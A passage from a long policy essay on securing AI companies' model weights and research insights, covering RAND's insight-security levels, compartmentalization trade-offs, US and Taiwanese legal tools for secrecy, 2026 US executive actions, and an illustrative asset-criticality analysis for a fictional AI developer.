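| Access | Everyone who plans or approves a large run | About 60 engineers |
| Medium | Plans, budgets, slides, memory | Mostly one code repository |
| Observability | High for anyone who learns a model's size and amount of data | Low |
| Transferability | Works for most language models | Needs similar chips and networks |
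| Shelf life | Perhaps two years, since the older advice stood for 26 months | Until the company replaces its chips |

The rule is worse in almost every respect. The company can protect it only by limiting who hears it, whereas controlling one repository is enough to protect the system.

The system is too large to memorize, but it is still a small file. At 40 characters a line, it takes up 1.6 megabytes, less than a millionth of the size of a two-terabyte model, so an alarm set to detect enormous transfers would miss it.

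The six characteristics don't cover what a thief needs to use the idea, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss separately. The Chinchilla rule is useless to someone who can't afford a large training run. But techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap, and a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download. If such a technique brings out a dangerous ability, it may deserve more protection than an idea worth far more money.

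### What RAND asked its experts

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten took part remotely in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether attackers at five levels of skill and resources could carry out each method of theft, and whether defences could stop it. The team combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attack and defence scores to look for places where a proposed security level was too weak or needlessly strong.

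The final catalogue has 44 methods of attack in nine categories, including hacking, compromised suppliers, break-ins and recruiting staff. Of these, 38 come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Five of the six new methods involve people talking, or being watched or overheard. A thief can easily learn the Chinchilla rule by overhearing a conversation, but can't get two terabytes of weights that way.

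The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal information at a conference without realising it. They also thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these rely on mistakes such as exposed passwords.

The scores are less trustworthy than the catalogue. If 16 out of 20 experts say that an attack is feasible, this doesn't show that it is easy or common. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

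The panel was also weighted toward security. RAND's list of participants' expertise has four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The concern about human sources may partly reflect this makeup. Twenty people can still produce a good list of dangers, because it takes only one to point out a danger the others missed. They are a much weaker guide to whether the precautions are worthwhile, especially when so few of them do the research those precautions would slow down.

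### Five levels, and what they do to a working day

RAND's insight security levels match the five groups of attackers in its report on weights:

| Level | Attacker's resources | Main change for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good security, such as a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
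| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Formal data classification, named compartments, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state behind them | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material, limits on travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state behind them | No remote work, one compartment per person at the top |

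The levels are cumulative and are meant for a company that already protects its weights to a suitable standard. The standard for its insights can be different. For example, a company that expects thieves to go after its weights might choose level 4 for those and level 2 for its insights.

Formal data classification starts at level 3. The company gives documents labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", based on the competitive harm and security risk of disclosing them. The label helps determine which compartment a document belongs to, who may approve access and where staff may store it. At level 2, managers make these decisions informally.

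Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen asks a manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary of only the data's effect. At level 3, the owner of the recipe's compartment has to authorise the summary, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. At level 4, two people must approve it, and Chen's copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary in a secure building, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches Chen's team on a removable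 drive.

Chen gets much the same answer from level 2 upwards, only with more delay. But Chen can't spot a mistake in the full recipe, a drawback that government compartments share.

The top two levels would also affect what staff do outside their research. At level 4, they leave their phones outside secure areas, get approval for foreign travel, report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them, and are checked on the way out. They can't use another company's cloud-based AI coding assistant for sensitive work. At level 5, they can discuss the ideas only in approved places and might have to live on site. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and need government help.

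The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Hardly anyone disputed that the measures most harmful to productivity had serious drawbacks or that strong security required them, but the experts disagreed about whether a company's ideas were valuable enough to justify them.

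### Would a short list of crown jewels be enough?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that companies might not be able to rely on guarding a few crown jewels, and that they should protect insights mainly through compartmentalization. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A company might, for example, put work on model designs and training data in separate compartments so that one disloyal employee can't take both.

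There is some evidence for a short list, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which ideas had made training language models more efficient. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023 over an older design. The Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use, contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits improvements that multiply. All the other ideas in the calculation together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

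A company that had kept those two ideas secret would have protected most of the value, but it would have had trouble picking them out at the time. In small tests, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the older design's computing power to reach the same result. At the scale of 2017's models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, it needed about one 77th. The Chinchilla rule also made little difference at first and mattered more as models grew. A committee that rated new ideas by small experiments could have put both of them too low. (The researchers' own experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations and the 88% is rough.)

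The lesser ideas are also worth a lot of money. One that cuts training costs by a factor of 2.6 would bring a $500 million run below $200 million.

RAND's conclusion therefore seems right, mainly because a company can't tell early enough which ideas will become its crown jewels. A compartment limits the loss whichever idea turns out to matter. But anyone inside the compartment can still repeat a one-sentence idea to a friend, and an AI coding assistant that can read all the company's code may suggest one team's secret technique to another.

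### The case for letting researchers talk

If a company divides 1,000 researchers into ten compartments of 100, a spy in one compartment can learn roughly a tenth of the secrets. But the number of pairs of researchers who can talk freely about their work also falls by about nine-tenths, from 499,500 to 49,500. Most of those pairs would never have spoken anyway, so the loss is smaller than that, but nobody can know beforehand which conversations would have been useful.

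Around 2015, academics blamed Apple's secrecy for slowing its work on AI, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy*. They complained that Apple's researchers didn't exchange ideas with the rest of the field. The article also cites Apple Maps as an example of what can go wrong when AI teams can't see what others in the same company are doing. These were outsiders' opinions, and academics have their own reasons to want companies to publish. Many other factors also affected whether Apple was ahead or behind in AI.

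Rivals also rediscover ideas, which trade-secret law allows. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had produced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that others had followed, all within about six months. Customers could see that the models worked this way, so the general idea could not stay hidden for long. Amodei also said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had made the same kind of engineering innovations as leading US companies.

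*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more broadly that companies with less computing power may catch up much more slowly if leading companies keep their innovations to themselves. But they still catch up in the long run, provided that the progress everyone shares doesn't stop completely. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

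A secret's value in the meantime depends on the kind of model the company is building. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for computing power and release date, lasting differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in scores. For the best models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. Among smaller models, though, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

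These figures measure secrecy only indirectly. The differences between companies reflect skilled engineers and good data as well as secret techniques, and a secret technique used in only one or two models would count as a peculiarity of those models, not as a difference between companies. The data also stop in March 2025. Still, they suggest that a thief without much computing power would gain more from learning how to build small, efficient models than from the recipe for the largest one.

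Publication also has benefits beyond the company that publishes. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of their study. A company that keeps every idea secret can still use what others publish, but if every company did this, there would be much less to use. Secrecy can also hold back work that makes AI safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative forum post, reports that leading developers keep at least some of their safety research internal. Other developers and independent researchers can't apply or check this research unless they find the same results themselves.

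Whether compartments are worthwhile depends on how much they slow research and how much harm leaks would do. Suppose leaks shorten a company's lead by two months each year, and compartments would stop them all. If the compartments slow research by 10%, the company loses about 1.2 months a year to them, so they are worth having. If they slow it by 20%, the company loses 2.4 months and would do better to accept the leaks. RAND's report doesn't estimate either figure, but a company could at least start measuring the slowdown by recording how long requests like Chen's take and how many of them staff abandon. The calculation covers only the company's own lead. If an idea would help someone build a weapon, a 20% slowdown might be worth accepting.

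### Which ideas deserve protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list considerations for deciding which insights to protect, such as whether an insight could enable harm and how likely others are to discover it, but they deliberately leave companies to weigh these. They also don't estimate the damage any particular theft would do or rank the measures within each level, so a company that can afford only half of the level 3 measures has to decide for itself which to adopt first.

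The report also doesn't match safeguards to types of insight, because the same insight usually exists in several forms. That is sensible, but it means a company can't look up "training recipe" and find the right level of protection, as an engineer can with a topic in a classification guide.

A company could deal with the uncertainty by making secrecy temporary by default. A new result could stay within its team for three months while the team tests it on larger models. After that, the team would have to give a reason for keeping it from the rest of the company, and the six characteristics would be a good basis for that decision. An idea that customers can already infer from the product probably shouldn't stay in a compartment, but the exact settings that make it work might belong in one, because they can take months of expensive experiments to find.

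## Whether a government can classify what an AI company makes

A company that puts a training technique in a compartment can still decide to publish it. A government worried about how a rival state would use the technique may want to make that decision itself. In the United States, the ordinary rules rarely allow this, because officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it.

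A model that a developer trains with its own staff and money meets none of these tests. If the Air Force pays the developer to train a version on radar records, officials can classify that version. The radar model could then be Secret while a far more capable model from the same developer has no classification.

The ownership condition comes from an executive order, so a president could remove it by signing a new order. That would probably achieve little, because the order mainly binds officials, along with the employees and contractors who accept its rules in return for access to secrets. A company that has never asked for access hasn't accepted those rules, so the government would need a law to stop it from publishing its own work. Congress has passed such laws for nuclear information and patents.

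### Information that is born secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is Restricted Data until the government releases it. The same applies to data about producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using them to generate energy. The definition does not depend on who owns the data. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out part of a bomb's design at home would have produced Restricted Data, even without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

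The government has seldom used this power on private work. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed. The company was already working under an agreement between the US and Australian governments, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused the classification.

An AI company could conceivably come under the Act already. If its model generated a new part of a weapon design, the output would be data about atomic weapons, whoever owned the model. It is much less clear whether the model's weights would count too.

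Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than officials. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists began withholding results in 1940, apparently led by Leo Szilard. One unpublished result was that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Although the graphite result could be stated in one sentence, withholding it may have delayed Germany considerably.

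Mark and Scher see the Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but AI research is harder to define in law than atomic weapons data. Few businesses need data about atomic weapons, while much of the software industry can use data about training models efficiently. A law that made all of this data secret from the moment it was created would cover even a student's homework. Congress would have to define a much narrower subject and revise the definition often as rare methods became common.

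### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the Act came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the explanation together from unclassified publications, interviews and factory tours. The government asked a federal court to stop the article because it contained Restricted Data.

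In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked the magazine from publishing the article. He didn't think readers could build a bomb from it, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Wrongly blocking the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom to publish, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can keep privately produced information secret in this way.

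The government therefore has one favourable decision, from a trial judge, and it concerned the most destructive weapon in existence. The case also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once other people can work out the same information, and AI companies regularly work out each other's ideas.

### Patent secrecy and Taiwan's core technologies

The US government normally publishes an invention when it grants a patent. Under a 1951 law, the US Patent Office shows defence agencies the applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. The inventor can claim compensation. Several thousand of these orders are in force, mostly on inventions the government helped pay for, but the law also applies to entirely private ones.

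In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a patent application for his encryption device. The university protested, and the government lifted the order within weeks. An AI developer can avoid such an order more easily by keeping its technique a trade secret and never applying for a patent, since an agency would then have no application to object to.

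Taiwan protects some private technology without classifying it. Since 2022 its National Security Act has included special offences for stealing "national core key technologies". The government lists a technology if a leak would seriously harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. The first list, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including processes for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer. The company still owns a listed technology and can use it commercially. Listing mainly changes the penalty for theft, which is three to ten years in prison if the thief means to use the secret abroad, and five to 12 years if the theft is for China or another hostile power.

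In August 2025 prosecutors brought the first case under these provisions, over the chipmaker TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They accused a former TSMC engineer, who had moved to the Taiwanese arm of the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, of getting two TSMC engineers to supply confidential details. They said the aim was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that it could win more of TSMC's business. The prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years, and later charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary too.

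Japan is not hostile to Taiwan, but for the lesser offence prosecutors need to prove only that the defendants meant to use the secret abroad. The American prosecutors of Linwei Ding had to show that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, and their espionage counts failed on that point. A US law like Taiwan's might have fitted Ding's conduct better, since there was plenty of evidence about his plans for a Chinese company. Such a law would make theft riskier without requiring anyone at the developer to hold a clearance. But it would punish only people the police can catch, so it would do little to deter hackers in other countries.

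### Free speech, algorithms and weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including much scientific writing. Mark and Scher conclude that it probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. Both favour restrictions and work for organisations concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, so they probably do not exaggerate the legal obstacles.

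Their distinction rests on a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program and objected to needing an arms-export licence to publish it. A district court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal decision as excluding object code, the version computers run, because it instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. The government dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court, so other courts don't have to follow either ruling.

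Weights resemble object code in that people can't simply read them. The comparison is imperfect because researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a scientist who publishes them may be trying to tell other scientists something. A court could reasonably disagree with Mark and Scher on this point.

Research papers are much closer to ordinary speech. An order forbidding someone to publish a paper is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops the speech beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

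A paper on efficient training would rarely meet that test. Suppose it let a hostile group train a dangerous model for $20 million instead of $100 million. The group would still have to raise the money, find the chips and spend months on the training, so the harm might be irreparable but would hardly be immediate. The government would have a stronger case against a short set of instructions for removing the safeguards from a model anyone can download.

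Mark and Scher think requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be easier to defend, because it can include deadlines and appeals. Either policy would need a new act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance, and a power to hold back an industry's main products would surely qualify. The usual rulemaking process is also slow, so a capability threshold could be obsolete before it took effect.

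The government therefore has its strongest legal case for classifying model weights, which may need classification least. Most leading US developers already keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons, so a government order would mainly affect companies that want to release theirs publicly. Ideas are harder for a company to keep secret, but the Constitution also limits the government most when it tries to classify them.

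### US policy in late 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed two documents on the security of advanced AI. Neither classifies a company's weights.

The first is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

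The secret here is the government's own test, which officials can classify in the usual way. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret threshold is sensible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that important developers may decline to take part, and that federal systems that collect sensitive details about many companies' models will attract thieves.

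The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days later. It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with AI companies. The government can share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, and help companies vet staff, secure data centres and resist malicious distillation. Companies can decline all of this help, but it is useful because a company can't easily find out by itself whether a job applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service.

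The memorandum is stricter about the government's own dependence on AI. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system that US forces rely on without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant temporary exceptions. So the firm requirements mostly concern criticality, while help with keeping the weights secret is optional. (The memorandum also promised a classified annex, so the public can't know everything that agencies have been told to do.)

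### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for voluntary access at the start of August. They classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Although it wasn't classified, the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed how much remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

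Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model while officials examined it.

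If so, the framework would come closer than either June document to treating commercial weights like a state secret, but only briefly. Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch. A developer that finished training on 1 March and planned a release on 1 June might submit its model around 2 May. For the two months before that, the finished weights would have had only the protection the company chose, and a thief could have copied them.

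The government has also shown that it can interrupt an AI service without classifying anything. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable US models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order can keep customers from using a dangerous model, but someone could still steal the model while the service is suspended.

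Later measures have stayed voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that at the end of September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A government can install a commercial model's weights on a classified network without classifying the model itself. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI later had the weights of its o3 model carried into the laboratory, where staff installed them on a classified network. Scientists could then use the model on secret problems without sending questions to OpenAI's servers.

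This protected the laboratory's information. Both a question about a warhead and its answer can be Restricted Data. Any weights that the laboratory trained further on weapons data would have the same protection.

Storing o3's weights at a weapons laboratory did not make them secret, because OpenAI kept its own copy on commercial servers and continued to sell access to the model. A thief would presumably target the company instead. To make weights secret, a government would have to control every copy, including those the developer uses to earn its income.

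Such arrangements are becoming more common. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum mentions agreements made in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks.

### Laboratories as strategic sites

Some writers think voluntary help is far too little. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and argues that no company can defend itself alone against a determined foreign state. Arnold also takes the harms of excessive government secrecy seriously and has written about them at length.

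Arnold proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, cleared staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

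The evidence Arnold cites is mostly about weak defences. A report by the company Gladstone AI described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the electricity its hardware uses. These are good reasons for better security but weaker reasons for classification, because classifying information doesn't physically protect the hardware or its power supply. Arnold's better argument for state involvement is that secure data centres take years to build, so the work has to start before anyone is sure that the models need them.

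The idea still has support. In late November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of leading developers is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be left to private business decisions.

### What secrecy would cost

Clearances would probably do the most immediate damage. The US government normally grants them only to citizens, and many of the people who build American AI are not citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at US institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, so the figures overstate how many would be ineligible. But a company that had to remove even a fifth of its best researchers from its main project would slow down at once, and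 some of those researchers might take what they know to a foreign competitor. A few of them may already be passing on secrets, as supporters of clearances would argue, but a citizenship rule is a crude way to find them and wouldn't catch a disloyal citizen.

Classification would also slow research for the people who stayed, for the same reasons that compartments slow it inside a company, and a state system would be harder to adjust. A company can quickly merge two compartments if they prove too strict, but a cleared researcher would need an official's permission to discuss a classified method with a university.

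Outsiders would lose much of their ability to check what companies and officials claim. The August framework isn't classified, but it has already drawn this complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit quoted by Nolan, objected that rules meant to stop companies endangering the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

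Nolan reports that some open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others thought exclusion might help smaller companies catch up, because they would face fewer demands. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger. More predictably, security will take a larger share of a small company's budget. If a basic programme costs $2 million a year, it would take 0.02% of a large developer's $10 billion budget, but 10% of a start-up's $20 million budget.

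### Lessons from seven compliance regimes

A government can also require good security without making anything a state secret. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, compared seven US schemes that get private organisations to follow security standards. They include the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, patients' records and payment cards. (One of the report's tables adds an eighth, for companies that sell cloud computing to the government.)

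Only one of the schemes, the National Industrial Security Program, is designed for classified information. Contractors must follow detailed procedures and can lose their clearance if they don't. A security manager told the researchers that the precise rules were easy to follow, while others found such rules too rigid. The scheme's use for AI is limited because a company can avoid it by not doing classified work. A developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary customers may not need the government's money enough to accept the rules.

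The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own computer security, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. Health officials found widespread failures once they began auditing hospitals and insurers instead of relying on self-assessments. AI developers' published security promises deserve the same caution as these self-assessments.

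Regulators also need staff and up-to-date rules. The number of investigators enforcing the health-records law fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. The cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites went more than a decade without an update, which would be far too slow for AI. Congress let the chemical scheme's legal authority expire in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to outline four options for AI:

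| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Standards for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The partnerships in the June memorandum belong in the bottom row, since companies can take the help they want and ignore the rest. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The researchers had too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to say which kind of scheme works best. Few of the 17 people they interviewed about AI security worked at an AI developer at the time.

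A mandatory security standard, the top row of the table, looks more promising than classification for protecting weights. It could set the minimum protection for every copy of a dangerous model from the start of training, whether or not the government had paid for the model, and inspectors could test that protection. It would also need an act of Congress, but it should raise fewer free-speech problems because it would regulate how a company stores a file rather than what its researchers may write. Congress could limit the burden on small firms by applying the standard only to models above a capability threshold. The standard wouldn't stop a developer from publishing instructions for making the model.

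## A worked analysis for an AI developer

Even if a law set a minimum standard for storing model weights, a developer would still have to decide how its weights compare with everything else it needs to protect. The example below shows how the methods work together at Quillmere, a fictional company that sells a chatbot and rents 100,000 processors to train its next model. All numbers about Quillmere are illustrative.

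### The scheduler comes first

Quillmere's leaders start with two objectives and give them equal weight. One is to finish training the next model by the end of September. The other is to serve customers without any interruption longer than an hour. After interviewing staff, the analysts shortlist three assets:

- The *cluster scheduler* is the software that assigns jobs to processors and restarts them after a fault.
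- The *weights* are those of Model 7, the company's best current model, with a backup in another building.
- The *training recipe* is what the research team knows about which data to use, in what order and with what settings.

Kertzner and colleagues define a crown jewel as a device, which would rule out the recipe. Quillmere uses the broader definition, which includes know-how.

The experts score how much the asset's failure would harm each objective, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the objective fails). The analysts multiply each score by the objective's weight and add up the results, as the electricity utility did.

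| Illustrative scores | Training (weight 0.5) | Serving customers (weight 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Recipe | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

Training stops almost completely without the scheduler, but the chatbot runs on separate servers and hardly needs it. If Quillmere lost its main copy of the weights, it could restore the backup within a day and offer customers an older model in the meantime. The chatbot doesn't use the recipe, and if the recipe were lost, the researchers could rebuild it from their code and memories in about two weeks.

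The ranking is sensible for these two objectives. Kertzner and colleagues suggest using such results to decide where to add spare equipment, which systems to update first and where operators need more training. Quillmere should do all three for its scheduler.

But the low score for the weights depends on the backup. Without it, the experts might score the weights at 0.6 for training and 1.0 for serving customers, which would put them first with 0.80.

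### Adding an objective about secrecy

Neither objective would fail if someone copied the weights, so the leaders add a third: no outsider obtains the means to run or re-create a model with dangerous capabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), supports this broad wording. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights and to other information that could help someone re-create the model, which would include the recipe.

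For this objective, the experts score how much harm could result if an outsider had a copy of each asset. They give the weights 1.0, because a thief could run the model at once. The recipe gets 0.8, because a thief would still need processors and months of training. The scheduler gets 0.1, because its code contains nothing dangerous.

| Illustrative scores | Training (0.3) | Serving customers (0.3) | Secrecy (0.4) | Total |
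|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Recipe | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Scheduler | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The scheduler has dropped from first place to last. Its scores for training and serving customers haven't changed, but those objectives now make up only 60% of the total. The weights and the recipe have risen because most of the harm from losing them comes from someone else having them, and the first version of the analysis didn't count that harm. Cancelling the spare scheduler because of the new ranking would be a mistake, since the company needs the scheduler as much as before.

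### How much secrecy has to matter

The leaders chose 0.4 for the secrecy objective by judgement, so the analysts check how much depends on it. If secrecy has a weight of *w* and the other two objectives share the rest equally, then:

*total = (1 − w) × total from the first table + w × secrecy score*

For the scheduler this gives 0.55 − 0.45*w*, and for the weights 0.20 + 0.80*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.28.

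| Illustrative weight of secrecy | Scheduler | Weights | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 (all three equal) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The weights therefore come first once the leaders consider secrecy a little over three-quarters as important as each of the other objectives, so they don't have to believe it matters more than training. The recipe overtakes the scheduler only when secrecy's weight reaches about 0.36.

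Second place is also less certain than first. If the experts lowered the recipe's secrecy score from 0.8 to 0.7, the recipe would tie with the scheduler. Ranking the assets by their largest product instead of the sum of their products gives the same order.

The objectives' weights are easy to manipulate. An infrastructure manager who wanted a bigger budget could argue for giving secrecy a weight of 0.25, which would return the scheduler to first place. The leaders should agree on the weights before they see any scores.

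The scheduler's secrecy score of 0.1 is the most doubtful. It is right if a thief gets only the scheduler's code, but an intruder who controls the running scheduler might be able to start a job that reads the model weights and sends them out. The score therefore assumes that every job needs separate permission to open the weights. If that assumption is wrong, the score should be much higher, and any score above 0.475 puts the scheduler first again. An engineer could check the permissions in an afternoon, which would be more useful than another week of debate about how to weight the objectives.

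### What each loss would cost

The totals rank the assets but don't show how large a loss would be, so Quillmere also carries out a business impact analysis. Each processor costs $2 an hour. If the scheduler fails and all 100,000 processors sit idle, the company loses $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day.

The leaders will accept a loss of $2 million per incident, which is the cost of ten hours of processor time. Quillmere saves a checkpoint every hour, so a failure can force it to repeat up to an hour of work, and reloading the job takes another hour. The technicians therefore have eight hours to get the scheduler running again.

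A partial failure could cost more. If a fault left a tenth of the processors idle and nobody noticed for 30 days, Quillmere would lose $14.4 million, about as much as in a three-day total outage. An alarm that detects only a complete stop would miss this kind of fault.

The $2 rate is only a rough measure of the loss. If Quillmere has a long rental contract, it pays for the processors whether or not they are working, so its real loss is time. A day's delay might do almost no harm, or it might do a great deal if a rival is about to launch a similar model.

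Copying the weights causes no outage, so an analysis based on downtime would put the loss at $0. Quillmere could estimate its lost sales instead. If it earns $40 million a month and a free copy of its model takes 10% of that for six months, it loses $24 million, as much as it would lose in five days without the scheduler.

That estimate still leaves out anyone hurt by what the thief does with the model. Quinn and colleagues want senior leaders to set the criteria for criticality and sensitivity, and to review them periodically. Quillmere's leaders decide that an asset rates high for confidentiality if it would significantly help someone cause mass casualties, whatever it would cost the company. The ratings are then:

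| Illustrative ratings | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Low | High | High |
| Weights | High | High | Moderate |
| Recipe | High | Moderate | Low |

All three assets would count as high-impact under the high-water mark, so Quillmere keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scheduler needs a spare and careful control over who can change it, while fewer people should know the recipe.

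### Levels and a short guide

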